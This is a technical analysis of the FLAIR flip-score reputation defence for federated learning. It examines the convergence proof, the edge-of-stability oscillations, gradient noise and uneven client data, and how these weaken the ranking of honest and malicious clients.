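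Their theorems do not cover rules that carry information between rounds, but the flip score method is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are malicious and c_max is 20. Twenty of the malicious clients send the most extreme updates and receive all the penalties for high scores. The other ten may still score higher than every honest client, yet the server rewards them in every round. All 20 penalties for low scores fall on the 70 honest clients. If this ranking persisted, the ten would hold about half of the total weight after ten rounds and about 85 per cent after 20. Their reputations would be better than those of the honest clients, and the defence would do more harm than a plain average, which limits the ten to 10 per cent of the weight.

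Setting c_max too high is less dangerous than setting it too low, but it slows the defence down. When the server penalises all c malicious clients, the remaining 2c_max − c penalties are spread over the m − c honest ones. The gap between the groups then grows by (m − 2c_max)/(m − c) per round before decay. With c = 20, this is 0.75 for c_max = 20 but only 0.25 for c_max = 40.

The server also takes longer to reduce the attackers' weights when there are many of them, even if c_max matches their number. With 45 malicious clients and c_max = 45, the server rewards only ten clients per round. The malicious clients still hold 38 per cent of the weight after the first round, and it takes about 50 rounds instead of ten to push each of them below a thousandth of a typical honest client's weight.

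### The convergence theorem

Sharma and colleagues also offer a proof that training with these weights converges. They adapt it from *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which proves that FedAvg converges when clients hold different kinds of data. Both proofs assume that every client's loss is *smooth*, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Some forms of linear and logistic regression meet these assumptions, but all the experiments train neural networks, whose losses generally do not.

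The theorem of Sharma and colleagues limits how far the expected loss after T rounds lies above its minimum:

excess loss ≤ 2L / (μ²(γ + T)) × (Σₖ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8G² + 8G²P₀ + μ²‖w₀ − w*‖²/4)

- pₖ is the weight of client k, and σₖ² limits the noise in its gradient.
- Γ measures how much the clients' data differ.
- G² limits the expected squared length of a gradient.
- P₀ is the total weight of the malicious clients at the start.
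- w₀ is the initial model and w* the best one.
- γ is the larger of 8L/μ and 1.

The expression in the second bracket does not depend on the number of rounds, T, so the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/T once T is large. The proof requires a learning rate that falls in the same proportion, but the experiments use a constant rate on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

The first term in the bracket grows as weight is concentrated in fewer clients. If 80 clients have equal weights, the sum of pₖ² is 1/80. If a few clients hold most of the weight, as in the estimate above, the sum is around 1/4, and the noise term is about twenty times as large.

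#### The assumption about reputations

Li and colleagues also make four of the five assumptions. The fifth is new, and requires that within any K rounds the reputations of malicious clients fall by at least one fixed amount and those of honest clients rise by at least another fixed amount, so the theorem assumes that the defence recognises the attackers. Sharma and colleagues support this assumption with a plot in which the average reputation of honest clients rises and that of malicious clients falls.

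Reputations can't keep separating in this way, because decay keeps them within limits. A reputation that fell by at least 1 every ten rounds would pass −60 after 600 rounds, which is impossible with the settings above. A constant attacker's reputation falls by 5.7 in the first ten rounds, by 0.3 between rounds 290 and 300, and by 0.04 between rounds 490 and 500. For a training run of fixed length, one could choose an amount so small that such an attacker's reputation always falls by at least that much every ten rounds. But honest reputations level off too, and each keeps fluctuating with chance penalties, so the assumption fails for individual honest clients long before that.

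The proof uses the assumption only to show that a malicious client's weight never exceeds its initial weight, so assuming that directly would repair the flaw.

A more serious problem is that the fifth assumption is unnecessary in the setting of the experiments. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, the term with G² is 8(s − 1)²G², where s is the number of local steps per round. This term measures how far clients drift apart between two averages, and it is zero when s = 1. The appendix of *FLAIR* multiplies both terms with G², including the one for malicious clients, by the same factor (s − 1)², but the final result omits it. This omission makes the printed limit looser than necessary but does not make it wrong. The clients in *FLAIR* take one local step, so both terms should be zero, including the only term that uses the fifth assumption.

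Attackers seem to do no harm in this proof because it assumes that every client, malicious or not, has a smooth and strongly convex loss and sends a gradient of that loss. A client that reverses an honest gradient violates this assumption, because it is in effect descending on the negative of an honest loss, which is concave. The proof therefore applies only to weighted averages of honest updates and does not establish that training converges under a directed deviation attack.

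### Which loss the model minimises

A server that gives client k the weight pₖ minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses, Σₖ pₖFₖ. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which client k's loss is half the squared distance from its own best model eₖ. The weighted sum is then lowest at the weighted average of the eₖ. Changing the weights moves this minimum, and the new one can be arbitrarily far from the old. The paper studies clients that take different numbers of local steps, which gives those that take more steps more weight than intended. In its simulations, the model missed the intended minimum even when the number of steps varied at random from round to round.

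Li and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the weights in advance. In *FLAIR*, the weights come from the reputations and change in every round, so the proof defines a different objective for each round. It then compares the model with a single best model w* and a single minimum, as if the objective stayed the same. If the weights converged, the theorem could describe the objective given by their final values. But with a decay factor of 0.99, the weights would keep changing even if the clients were interchangeable.

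Suppose a model has one parameter, and its best value is −1 for half of the 80 honest clients and +1 for the other half. With equal weights, the target is 0. With the concentrated weights estimated earlier, the target would typically be about 0.5 away from 0, and it would shift as different clients received the largest weights. If some honest clients regularly ranked at the penalized end because of their data, their weights would shrink like an attacker's, and the model would stop learning from them.

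Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, define a more suitable goal, which is to minimise the plain average of the honest clients' losses. They argue that a server must therefore use each honest client about equally often, as well as keep malicious ones out. They trained on MNIST with 20 honest clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients held different digits, plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, while two robust rules, Krum and the median, reached 89.9 and 80.4 per cent. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the most common digits.

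*FLAIR* has no theorem about this goal, and known limits suggest that no theorem could guarantee it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when honest clients hold different data, it may be impossible to reach the exact optimum while some clients are malicious. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) explains that this is because a server cannot tell a malicious client from an honest one with an unusual loss. The smallest achievable error grows with the differences between honest clients and with the share of malicious ones.

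No method can guarantee anything once the share of malicious clients exceeds a certain limit. That limit is at most 1/(B² + 2), where B is one measure of how much honest clients differ. This bound is a half if B is 0 and a third if B is 1. Sharma and colleagues describe their defence as guaranteed to work whenever c ≤ c_max < m/2, which could hold only if honest clients were sufficiently alike.

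## Step size, curvature and when exact gradients change sign

The weights are reliable only if the ranking is, and the ranking is useful only if honest clients rarely reverse large entries of the previous global update. In their slides, Sharma and colleagues base this expectation on three assumptions: a smooth loss, a small, "well-chosen" learning rate, and inertia in the gradients, which makes large changes of direction unusual. *FLAIR* makes the claim for a model that is approaching an optimum while no attack is under way.

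They don't state how small the learning rate has to be for this. The third assumption, inertia, follows from the other two, smoothness and short steps, if clients compute exact gradients. Suppose that every honest client computes the exact gradient of the same loss, with no noise from small batches and no differences between datasets. All honest updates are then identical, and the global update equals them once the malicious clients no longer have any weight.

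### A limit on honest flips

Neither *TESSERACT* nor *FLAIR* contains the following bound, but it takes only two steps. Let Δ be the last global update and Δ′ the honest update in the next round. If the two have opposite signs at coordinate j, the value crossed zero on its way from one to the other, so it is no larger than the change it went through. A value that goes from +0.02 to −0.01, for instance, has changed by 0.03. Squaring these values and adding them up over all flipped coordinates gives

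flip score ≤ ‖Δ′ − Δ‖²

The other step uses smoothness. The model has moved by Δ, so its gradient has changed by at most L‖Δ‖, and the update, which is the gradient times −η, by at most ηL‖Δ‖. Therefore

flip score ≤ (ηL)² · ‖Δ‖²

If ηL is 0.1, an honest client's flip score is at most 1 per cent of the squared length of the previous update. If ηL is 2, the limit is 400 per cent, which is too high to be useful because even an update that exactly reversed the previous one would score only 100 per cent.

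The bound also guarantees that a malicious client sending the exact opposite of the honest update gets a higher flip score than the honest client, as long as ηL is below about 0.41. Leaving aside zeros in the reference direction, each coordinate flips in exactly one of the two updates, so the two scores add up to the squared length of the honest update. With ηL = 0.1, the honest update keeps at least 90 per cent of the previous length, and its score is at most 1 per cent of the previous squared length. The malicious score is then at least 0.81 − 0.01 = 80 per cent of the previous squared length, which is at least 80 times the honest score.

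This only requires the loss to be smooth between two successive models, which fits the slides' condition that it be smooth around the current model. In *FLAIR*'s convergence theorem, the learning rate never exceeds 1/(4L), so honest flips stay below 6.25 per cent. The experiments use learning rates of 0.01 or up to 0.1, and Sharma and colleagues don't report L for any of their networks.

Strictly speaking, their MNIST network has no finite L, because its max-pooling layers pass on only the largest of several values, and the gradient can jump when a different value becomes the largest. A jump caused by one image should have little effect on an average over thousands, so the bound may still hold approximately.

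### One parameter

The bound is a worst case. A model with a single parameter w and the loss ½λw² shows what actually happens. The number λ is the *curvature*, the rate at which the gradient changes as w moves. The gradient is λw, and a step of gradient descent takes w to w − ηλw, so the next gradient is (1 − ηλ) times the last. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature λ | Next gradient as a multiple of the last | Flip score relative to the last squared update | Limit from the bound |
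|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 3.61 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

At curvature 5, the model approaches the minimum from one side and the gradient never changes sign. At 10, it reaches the minimum in one step. At 15, it overshoots, and each step reverses the gradient's sign and halves its size. At 19, each step also reverses the sign, but the gradient keeps 90 per cent of its size. Above 20, which is 2/η, each step lands further from the minimum than the last and training diverges.

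A learning rate η can therefore be small enough for training to converge but too large for the gradient to keep its sign. Convergence requires a curvature below 2/η, while keeping the sign requires one below 1/η. Someone who picks the learning rate by checking that the loss goes down could easily choose one for which the curvature lies between 1/η and 2/η.

Rprop, a training method from the 1990s, treats a sign change as a sign that the last step jumped over a minimum. It keeps a separate step size for each parameter, increasing it while the gradient keeps its sign and reducing it when the sign changes. The flip score treats a client's sign changes as a possible reason to distrust that client. If all clients flip the same coordinates at once, overshooting is the more plausible explanation.

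### Several parameters

With more than one parameter, the curvature depends on the direction. For a quadratic loss, the gradient behaves as in the one-parameter model along each of the perpendicular *eigenvectors* of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). But these directions usually don't line up with the parameter axes, so a single coordinate of the gradient can change sign even when no curvature exceeds 1/η.

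Suppose there are two parameters, the curvature is 5 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (1, −1), and η is again 0.1. A gradient of (1, 0.1) becomes (0.68, −0.13) after one step. The second coordinate has changed sign, although the gradient's components along both eigenvectors have kept theirs. But the flip score is less than 2 per cent of the previous gradient's squared length, so such flips do little harm.

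Inertia may not improve as the model approaches an optimum. The gradient along each eigenvector shrinks at its own rate, so the slowest-shrinking part eventually makes up most of the update. Suppose the step size η is 0.1, the curvatures are 15 and 1, and both parts start out equal. After ten rounds the steep part has fallen to 0.1 per cent of its initial size and the flat part to 35 per cent, so hardly any of the update changes sign. If the curvatures are 19 and 5, the steep part falls to 35 per cent and the flat part to 0.1 per cent, and almost the entire update reverses in every round. Neural networks tend to have many nearly flat directions, so the oscillating part should dominate only if the largest curvature gets close to 2/η.

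### Curvature rises during training

Unfortunately, it often does get that close. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks on the whole training set at every step, so the gradients were exact. They tracked the *sharpness*, the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. When it passed 2/η, the model began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic example predicts.

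But training didn't diverge. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability* and found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer trained on text.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) build on earlier work by Damian and others to explain why the swings stay limited. Away from the middle of the swing, the gradient contains an extra term that pushes the model towards lower sharpness and grows with the square of the amplitude. Large swings therefore bring the sharpness back below 2/η. The swings then shrink, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats. More commonly, several directions reach the threshold together and the model oscillates along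 all of them.

Reducing the learning rate helps less than one might expect, because it raises the threshold and the sharpness can then rise to the new level. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new threshold.

A small enough learning rate η keeps the sharpness from ever reaching 2/η, but training can then be very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a rate of 0.16. That would only prevent growing oscillations. Keeping ηL below 0.41, so that the bound guarantees the ranking, would require a rate of about 0.0002 and some 80,000 steps.

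The sharpness rises less in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically falls again at the end of training. Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, changes the threshold. Polyak momentum with a common setting of 0.9 raises it from 2/η to 3.8/η.

### Whether the oscillation shows in single parameters

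The flip score measures individual parameters, but these experiments track movement along eigenvectors. Movement along an eigenvector may be spread over millions of parameters, each of which changes only slightly.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the model at the edge of stability as a slowly drifting centre plus an oscillation that changes sign at every step. If the oscillation is large enough, two successive gradients point in nearly opposite directions, and Marion cites experiments on several kinds of network that found this. A negative cosine between successive updates sets a lower bound on the flip score. If the cosine is −ρ, at least a share ρ² of the new update's squared length must lie in flipped coordinates, because only those coordinates contribute negative terms to the cosine and a smaller share couldn't produce −ρ. At a cosine of −0.9, the flipped share is at least 81 per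 cent, however the eigenvector is spread over the parameters.

If the drift is larger than the oscillation, whether any signs flip depends on how each is spread across the coordinates. For example, a model with four parameters might have a drift of length 6 and a perpendicular oscillation of length 2. If the drift is (3, 3, 3, 3) and the oscillation is (1, −1, 1, −1), the updates alternate between (4, 2, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 4), and no coordinate changes sign. If the drift is (6, 0, 0, 0) and the oscillation is (0, 2, 0, 0), the second coordinate changes sign at every update and contributes 10 per cent of the update's squared length. The angle between successive updates is the same in both cases.

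In *diagonal linear networks*, a toy model, each input has its own pair of weights, so oscillations are visible in single coordinates. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) reports that with exact gradients and large steps, the oscillations occur mainly in the coordinates that a sparse solution, one with few non-zero entries, would use. With stochastic gradients, all coordinates fluctuate about equally. If larger networks behave similarly, sign flips from honest clients at the edge of stability would affect the parameters that matter most to the task, but that is a large extrapolation from such a simple model.

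### What oscillation does to the ranking

With exact gradients, all honest clients flip the same coordinates and get the same score, so a high score doesn't distinguish one honest client from another. But their high scores do change where the attackers rank. In the one-parameter example with curvature 19, the honest clients send −0.9 times the last update. A malicious client that reverses the sign sends +0.9 times the last update, which agrees with the reference direction and scores zero.

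The attackers have moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom even though the previous update was honest. Strong oscillation is therefore another good reason for the lower cut, besides the poisoned reference that Sharma and colleagues had in mind.

The worst case lies in between, when exactly half of the honest update's squared length has flipped. The scores of an update and its opposite add up to the squared length, so in this case both get the same score and the ranking gives no information about who is malicious. The flipped share is likely to be near one half when the drift and the oscillation have similar lengths.

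Training can spend some time in this range. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) divides full-batch training into a stable descent, a turbulent transition with large gradient spikes, and a steady oscillation whose size varies smoothly. During the transition, the sharpness repeatedly crosses the threshold, so the oscillation grows and shrinks several times. In one run by Cohen and colleagues, the oscillation grew for about 215 steps before the loss first spiked. Attackers whom the server has already penalised many times would gain little from the transition, since their reputations recover so slowly, but attackers who first became active during it would be harder to recognise.

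The problem also occurs with other optimisers. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), Regis and Chewi extend their model of the oscillation to momentum and to Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each parameter.

### Which kinds of training fit the assumption

Inertia is safest to assume when the curvature has a known limit, L, and the learning rate is well below 1/L. In regularised logistic regression, for example, L can be calculated from the data. For neural networks, the early rounds are the most favourable, particularly if the learning rate starts near zero, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Sharma and colleagues. Long training of a deep network at an ordinary learning rate is the least favourable, because the sharpness has time to reach the threshold.

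The experiments in *FLAIR* probably fall on both sides of the threshold. Multiplying the number of rounds by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training has gone, because Cohen and colleagues found that, for many networks, runs at different learning rates follow the same path until each reaches its threshold. This product is 5 for MNIST, 20 for the Shakespeare text data, roughly 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. The VGG network described above finished training on CIFAR-10 when the product was about 15.

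MNIST is an easy task, and the run's learning rate of 0.01 puts the curvature threshold at 200. A vision transformer that Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained at the same rate took about 2,900 steps to reach that curvature, and the MNIST run has only 500 rounds. Honest clients' gradients in the MNIST run probably kept most of their signs, apart from changes caused by noise.

At the peak rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, flips along the sharpest direction begin at a curvature of 10, and growing oscillations begin at 20. The VGG network started at 6.3, so its curvature would not have had to rise much to reach the first threshold. These thresholds are only a guide, because Sharma and colleagues trained a different network, a ResNet-18, with small batches, which tend to keep the sharpness lower and stop it from settling at a predictable value. Plotting the honest clients' flip scores during training would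 be an easy check, but *FLAIR* plots them only for MNIST, where inertia was most likely to hold.

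## Why honest clients' updates flip: noise, uneven data and local training

Small steps keep the exact gradient from changing much between rounds, but each honest client only estimates the gradient from a small batch of its own data. Two honest clients can therefore send updates with opposite signs even when they start from the same model. A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the true gradient's part of the update and the noise by the same factor.

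### A mean plus noise

Suppose that the honest clients' values at one coordinate follow a bell curve with mean a and standard deviation σ, and that the reference direction has the same sign as a. An honest client's chance of flipping the coordinate then depends only on the *mean-to-noise ratio* r = |a|/σ:

probability of a flip = Φ(−r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give an equivalent formula. They justify the bell curve by the central limit theorem, since a batch gradient is an average over many examples. The approximation is worse for small batches and for parameters that only a few examples affect.

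The flip score depends on squared values. Their average at the coordinate is σ²(1 + r²), and the share of it that comes from flips is

flipped share = Φ(−r) − r · φ(r) / (1 + r²)

where φ(r) is the height of the standard bell curve at r. The last two columns of the table compare two kinds of malicious client with an honest one. One computes an honest update on its own batch and reverses every sign. The other knows the mean of the honest updates exactly and sends its opposite.

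| Mean-to-noise ratio | Honest coordinates that flip | Honest flipped share | Score of a reversed honest update (honest = 1) | Score of the reversed mean (honest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 870 | 690 |
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 26 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 17% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 42% | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

Squaring greatly reduces the weight of honest clients' flips when the ratio is 1. These clients flip about one coordinate in six, but mostly where their values are close to zero, so the flips make up only 4 per cent of the squared size. When the ratio is 0.1, the flipped values are almost as large as the others, so squaring makes little difference.

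The reversed mean contains no noise, so its score shrinks with the mean. Below a ratio of about 0.47, it scores lower than an honest update, and the attacker moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The lower cut can then catch the attacker, but near 0.47 the score does not separate the reversed mean from an honest update.

The ratio grows only with the square root of the batch size, so raising it from 0.1 to 1 would take a batch 100 times as large. On MNIST, that would mean 3,200 images instead of 32, but each client holds only about 600.

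### The contrast near convergence

As a model approaches an optimum, the mean gradient goes to zero. The noise usually doesn't, because the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions. (A network that fits every training example perfectly is an exception, since each example's gradient then vanishes.) Later stages of training therefore correspond to lower rows of the table, and the contrast between an honest update and a reversed one falls from a factor of hundreds towards 1.

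Sharma and colleagues rely on the ranking to adapt, because all flip scores should fall together as the model settles. The scores do fall if the learning rate falls, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But if the learning rate and noise stay constant, honest clients' scores rise as the mean update shrinks. The honest score per coordinate is 0.006σ² when the mean is 2σ, 0.08σ² when it is σ, and 0.5σ² when it is zero.

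Ranking the scores still works when they all rise or fall together. But near convergence, honest and malicious scores also become similar, and ranking can't correct for that.

The server needs more contrast when honest clients' scores vary more. The MNIST network has about 510,000 parameters. If the noise in each were independent, an honest client's score would vary by only about 0.3 per cent, and a factor of 1.4 would be more than enough. Scores vary more with real gradients, because a few badly classified images in a batch of 32 can enlarge the whole update.

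Suppose instead that the squared lengths of updates vary between clients with a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and that 20 of 100 clients reverse their updates at a ratio of 0.1. With c_max = 20, the server would penalise the malicious clients in about 60 per cent of rounds and the honest ones in about 35 per cent. At a decay factor of 0.99, these rates give a reputation gap of 25, so the malicious clients would still have almost no weight.

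That estimate assumes the reference direction is correct. Suppose the ratio is 0.1 and most of the weight is on a few honest clients, so that the global update is about as noisy as an average over four. Its sign is then right at only 58 per cent of the coordinates, and a reversed update would score only 5 per cent more than an honest one. The server would penalise malicious clients in about 42 per cent of rounds and honest ones in 39 per cent. The resulting gap of about 3 is smaller than the typical chance variation among honest clients. An equal average over 80 honest clients would get 81 per cent of the signs right, so concentrating the weight removes much of an already weak signal.

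A client that reverses a tiny gradient does little harm, which gives some protection. If such clients push the model away from the optimum, the mean gradient grows and the contrast between them and honest clients returns. They could keep the model from settling completely, but probably couldn't drive it far away by reversing signs alone.

### Negative correlation after training has settled

The noise in one round depends slightly on the noise in the round before, although so far we have treated them as independent. This dependence makes honest clients flip slightly more than half of their coordinates once training has settled.

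Researchers use this effect to detect convergence. In the 1980s, Georg Pflug proposed taking the inner product of successive stochastic gradients and tracking the average. Chee and Toulis developed this idea into a formal test in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* (2017). Training with a constant learning rate has a *transient phase*, in which the model moves towards the optimum and successive gradients tend to point in similar directions. In the *stationary phase* that follows, the model fluctuates around the optimum, and they prove that the expected inner product is negative.

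The loss ½λw² shows why. Let the stochastic gradient be g = λw + ξ, where ξ is fresh noise with variance σ². The next model is then

w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηξ

In the stationary phase, w and w′ have the same variance V, so V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

The variance of the gradient is λ²V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − ηλ). The covariance of g with the next gradient, λw′ + ξ′, is

λ²(1 − ηλ)V − ηλσ² = −ηλσ² / (2 − ηλ)

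Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of exactly −ηλ/2.

*On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion, 2020) shows that, for small steps, the minus sign comes from gradient noise and not from the model jumping back and forth across the minimum. A chance push in one direction displaces the model and the next gradient pulls it back, so the noise contributes −ηλσ² to the covariance. The exact gradients at successive models still point the same way on average, and contribute about +½ηλσ².

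If ηλ is 0.1, the correlation between successive gradients is −0.05, and they have opposite signs 51.6 per cent of the time. If ηλ is 1, they have opposite signs two-thirds of the time. As ηλ approaches 2, where training becomes unstable, the correlation approaches −1.

The effect is weaker in federated learning because the reference averages several clients' noise, while each client's next update contains its own. With K equally weighted clients and small steps, the correlation is roughly −ηλ/(2√K). At ηλ = 0.1 and K = 4, honest clients would flip about 50.8 per cent of coordinates, and their flipped share would be 51.6 per cent. A client that reverses an honest update would have a flipped share of 48.4 per cent, so its expected score would be slightly lower than an honest client's.

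Such weak signals are hard to use. Pesme and colleagues proved that even for a quadratic loss, Pflug's average can need more than about 1/η² steps before its sign is reliable, while the model settles in about 1/η steps. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps compared with 100 at a learning rate η of 0.01. In their test with 20 parameters, the average behaved like a random walk and their algorithm cut the learning rate far too early. A server that ranks clients has an easier task because it compares them within the same round, but it relies on a similarly small difference.

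A model can also settle in some directions long before others. A direction with curvature λ takes roughly 1/(ηλ) rounds to settle, where η is the learning rate. In the MNIST experiment, with 500 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, directions with curvature 10 would settle within a few dozen rounds, while those with curvature below 0.2 would still be moving at the end. The honest updates probably mixed steady movement in flat directions with noise in steep ones.

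A server could check for this without knowing who is malicious. If the median client's flipped share is close to one half, the reference gives almost no information about the direction of honest clients' updates, and the server could leave reputations unchanged in that round. Neither *TESSERACT* nor *FLAIR* includes such a check.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Batch noise affects all clients alike, so the penalties it causes even out over many rounds. Penalties caused by differences in data don't even out, because the same clients can be affected each time. A hospital that treats mainly children, for example, will have unusual patients in every round, and its updates may always be extreme.

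The result that honest clients' reputations average zero depends on rankings being random. Sharma and colleagues state this assumption, and they claim equal expected reputations only for data distributed identically across clients. But their experiments use uneven data by default, so the assumption does not apply to them.

Small differences in how often the server penalises honest clients have large effects on their weights, because reputations add up over many rounds and the weights are exponential in the reputations. Suppose the server penalises a typical honest client in 25 per cent of rounds, with the usual decay factor of 0.99. An honest client penalised in 30 per cent of rounds will have a reputation 5 lower on average, and about 1/150 of the typical weight. At 35 per cent, the reputation is 10 lower and the weight is about 1/22,000 of the typical weight.

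Suppose ten honest clients train a model with one parameter. Each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and that client's best value, which is 0 for nine clients and 10 for the tenth. The plain average of the losses is lowest when the parameter is 1. At that point, the nine clients each send an update of −η, while the tenth sends +9η.

If the parameter rose in the last round, the nine clients each score η² and the tenth scores zero, the lowest. If it fell, the nine score zero and the tenth scores 81η², the highest. With c_max = 1, the server penalises the tenth client either way. After ten rounds, that client has about 1/5,000 of a typical client's weight and the model is moving towards 0. As it does, the tenth client's gradient grows from 9 to 10, which makes the client stand out even more. The client was already behaving well when it was penalised, so it can't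 regain its reputation by behaving well.

In a network with many parameters, a client like this would rank at the top more often. Its updates would be longer than the others', and near convergence a large part of them would oppose the last global update.

Sharma and colleagues answer that their defence doesn't discriminate against clients with unique data unless those clients' gradients consistently oppose the benign direction, in which case including them would most likely hurt the global model. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the tenth client opposes the majority when its data require a different model, and leaving it out helps only the other nine.

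Other defences have the same difficulty. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the RECESS defence in 2023, say that existing methods cannot distinguish honest outliers from malicious gradients, and that the resulting model generalises less well.

### The test with uneven labels

*FLAIR* tests uneven data using a method from Fang and colleagues. The method divides the clients evenly into as many groups as there are classes, so with MNIST's ten digits and 100 clients, there are ten groups of ten. Each image goes to the group for its own digit with probability b, the *bias*, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. The clients in each group split its images evenly.

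| Bias b | Images of the group's own digit per client | Images of each other digit per client |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 (default) | 300 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 480 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 540 | 7 |

If all digits are equally common, a bias of 0.1 is an even split, while at a bias of 0.9 a batch of 32 images contains about 29 of the same digit.

Sharma and colleagues report that test accuracy on MNIST stayed stable from 0.1 to 0.8 and dipped slightly at 0.9, both with and without an attack. This is evidence that the defence tolerates label skew. A client with 480 images of one digit has very different data from a client with 13, and if such differences generally disrupted the ranking, accuracy should have fallen well before 0.9.

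But no client in the test is isolated. Every group is equally skewed, and each client specialises in the same digit as nine others. If the server reduced half of a group to almost zero weight, the model could still learn that digit from the rest. Overall accuracy also does not clearly show which clients have lost influence, and *FLAIR* does not report accuracy for each digit.

The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to the difficult case. It has ten classes but only ten clients, so each group has one client, which holds about half of its class's training images. The server penalises four clients per round, and if one of them keeps losing reputation, the model loses most of the benefit of those images. *FLAIR* loses some accuracy on CIFAR-10 when nobody attacks, which fits this explanation, though other causes are possible.

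Sharma and colleagues split the other two datasets differently, dividing the Shakespeare text in sequence and the FEMNIST characters by writer. These splits produce more natural kinds of unevenness, but the researchers tested only one level of each.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, studied uneven data much more systematically. They tested nine defences in six scenarios, covering differences in labels, in the appearance of the inputs and in the amount of data, and found that performance fell significantly. They attribute this to the defences' assumption that honest clients lie close together and malicious ones stand apart, when honest clients actually vary more if their data differ.

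These were defences against backdoors, so the results don't directly measure how well the flip score detects a directed deviation attack. The explanation applies to the flip score better than the numbers do, since the flip score is also used to look for extremes.

In one scenario that would test the flip score particularly well, Ye and colleagues add noise to the clients' images and increase it from the first client to the last. The same client always has the noisiest data, so if image noise affects the flip score, the clients would rank in a fixed order even without an attack. Their loan data, divided among 51 clients by the applicants' states, would show whether natural differences between clients also produce a fixed ranking.

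### Training conditions that FLAIR did not test

Sharma and colleagues call their intuition "remarkably stable across different learning algorithms, models, and datasets". But in their experiments, every client takes one local step, takes part in every round and uses the same learning rate. They describe the optimiser only as SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and do not mention momentum. The claims below about other conditions are therefore predictions.

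When clients have similar data, taking several local steps before sending an update should make the flip score more reliable. If each client takes 25 steps and its gradient barely changes along the way, the mean part of the update grows 25-fold but independent noise grows only fivefold. A mean-to-noise ratio of 0.1 then becomes 0.5, and honest clients flip 31 per cent of coordinates instead of 46 per cent.

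Local training could make the ranking less fair to clients with different data. The part of a gradient that comes from a client's unusual data grows 25 times, so it stands out more clearly from the noise and the client's place in the ranking becomes more predictable. The model also moves further between rounds, so the smoothness bound on honest flips would have to use roughly 25ηL in place of ηL. At a learning rate of 0.01, the bound would then guarantee the ranking only for curvatures up to about 1.6 instead of 41.

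Clients may also take different numbers of steps. In FedAvg, a client with 1,200 examples takes twice as many steps as a client with 600 if each makes the same number of passes over its data. Its update can be almost twice as long and its flip score almost four times as high. The server would then tend to penalise the clients with the most data, which FedAvg weights most heavily.

With partial participation, the server draws a new sample of clients each round, so the reference comes from one group and the updates from another. If many clients in the last sample had similar data, the next sample's updates may reverse part of the reference direction only because they come from different clients.

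Choosing c_max also becomes harder, because the number of malicious clients changes from round to round. Suppose that 20 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients each round. On average four will be malicious, but about 37 per cent of samples will contain more. The server would have to set c_max to eight for the number of malicious clients to exceed it in only about 1 per cent of rounds, and it would then penalise 16 of the 20 clients.

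Reputations would also build up slowly. In a population of 1,000, each client takes part about once in 50 rounds, so ten appearances take about 500 rounds. *FLAIR* gives no rule for absent clients. If their reputations keep decaying by 1 per cent per round, they lose about 40 per cent between appearances. Even a malicious client that the server penalises every time would then keep about 15 per cent of a typical honest client's weight, assuming that c_max is four and honest clients are penalised a quarter of the time. If reputations stay frozen during absences, the effects of penalties last longer, including those an honest client receives by bad luck in its first few appearances.

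Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synchronous training. In an asynchronous system, a slow client might send an update that it computed from a model several rounds old. The update's signs could disagree with those of the latest global update just because the global model has changed since then.

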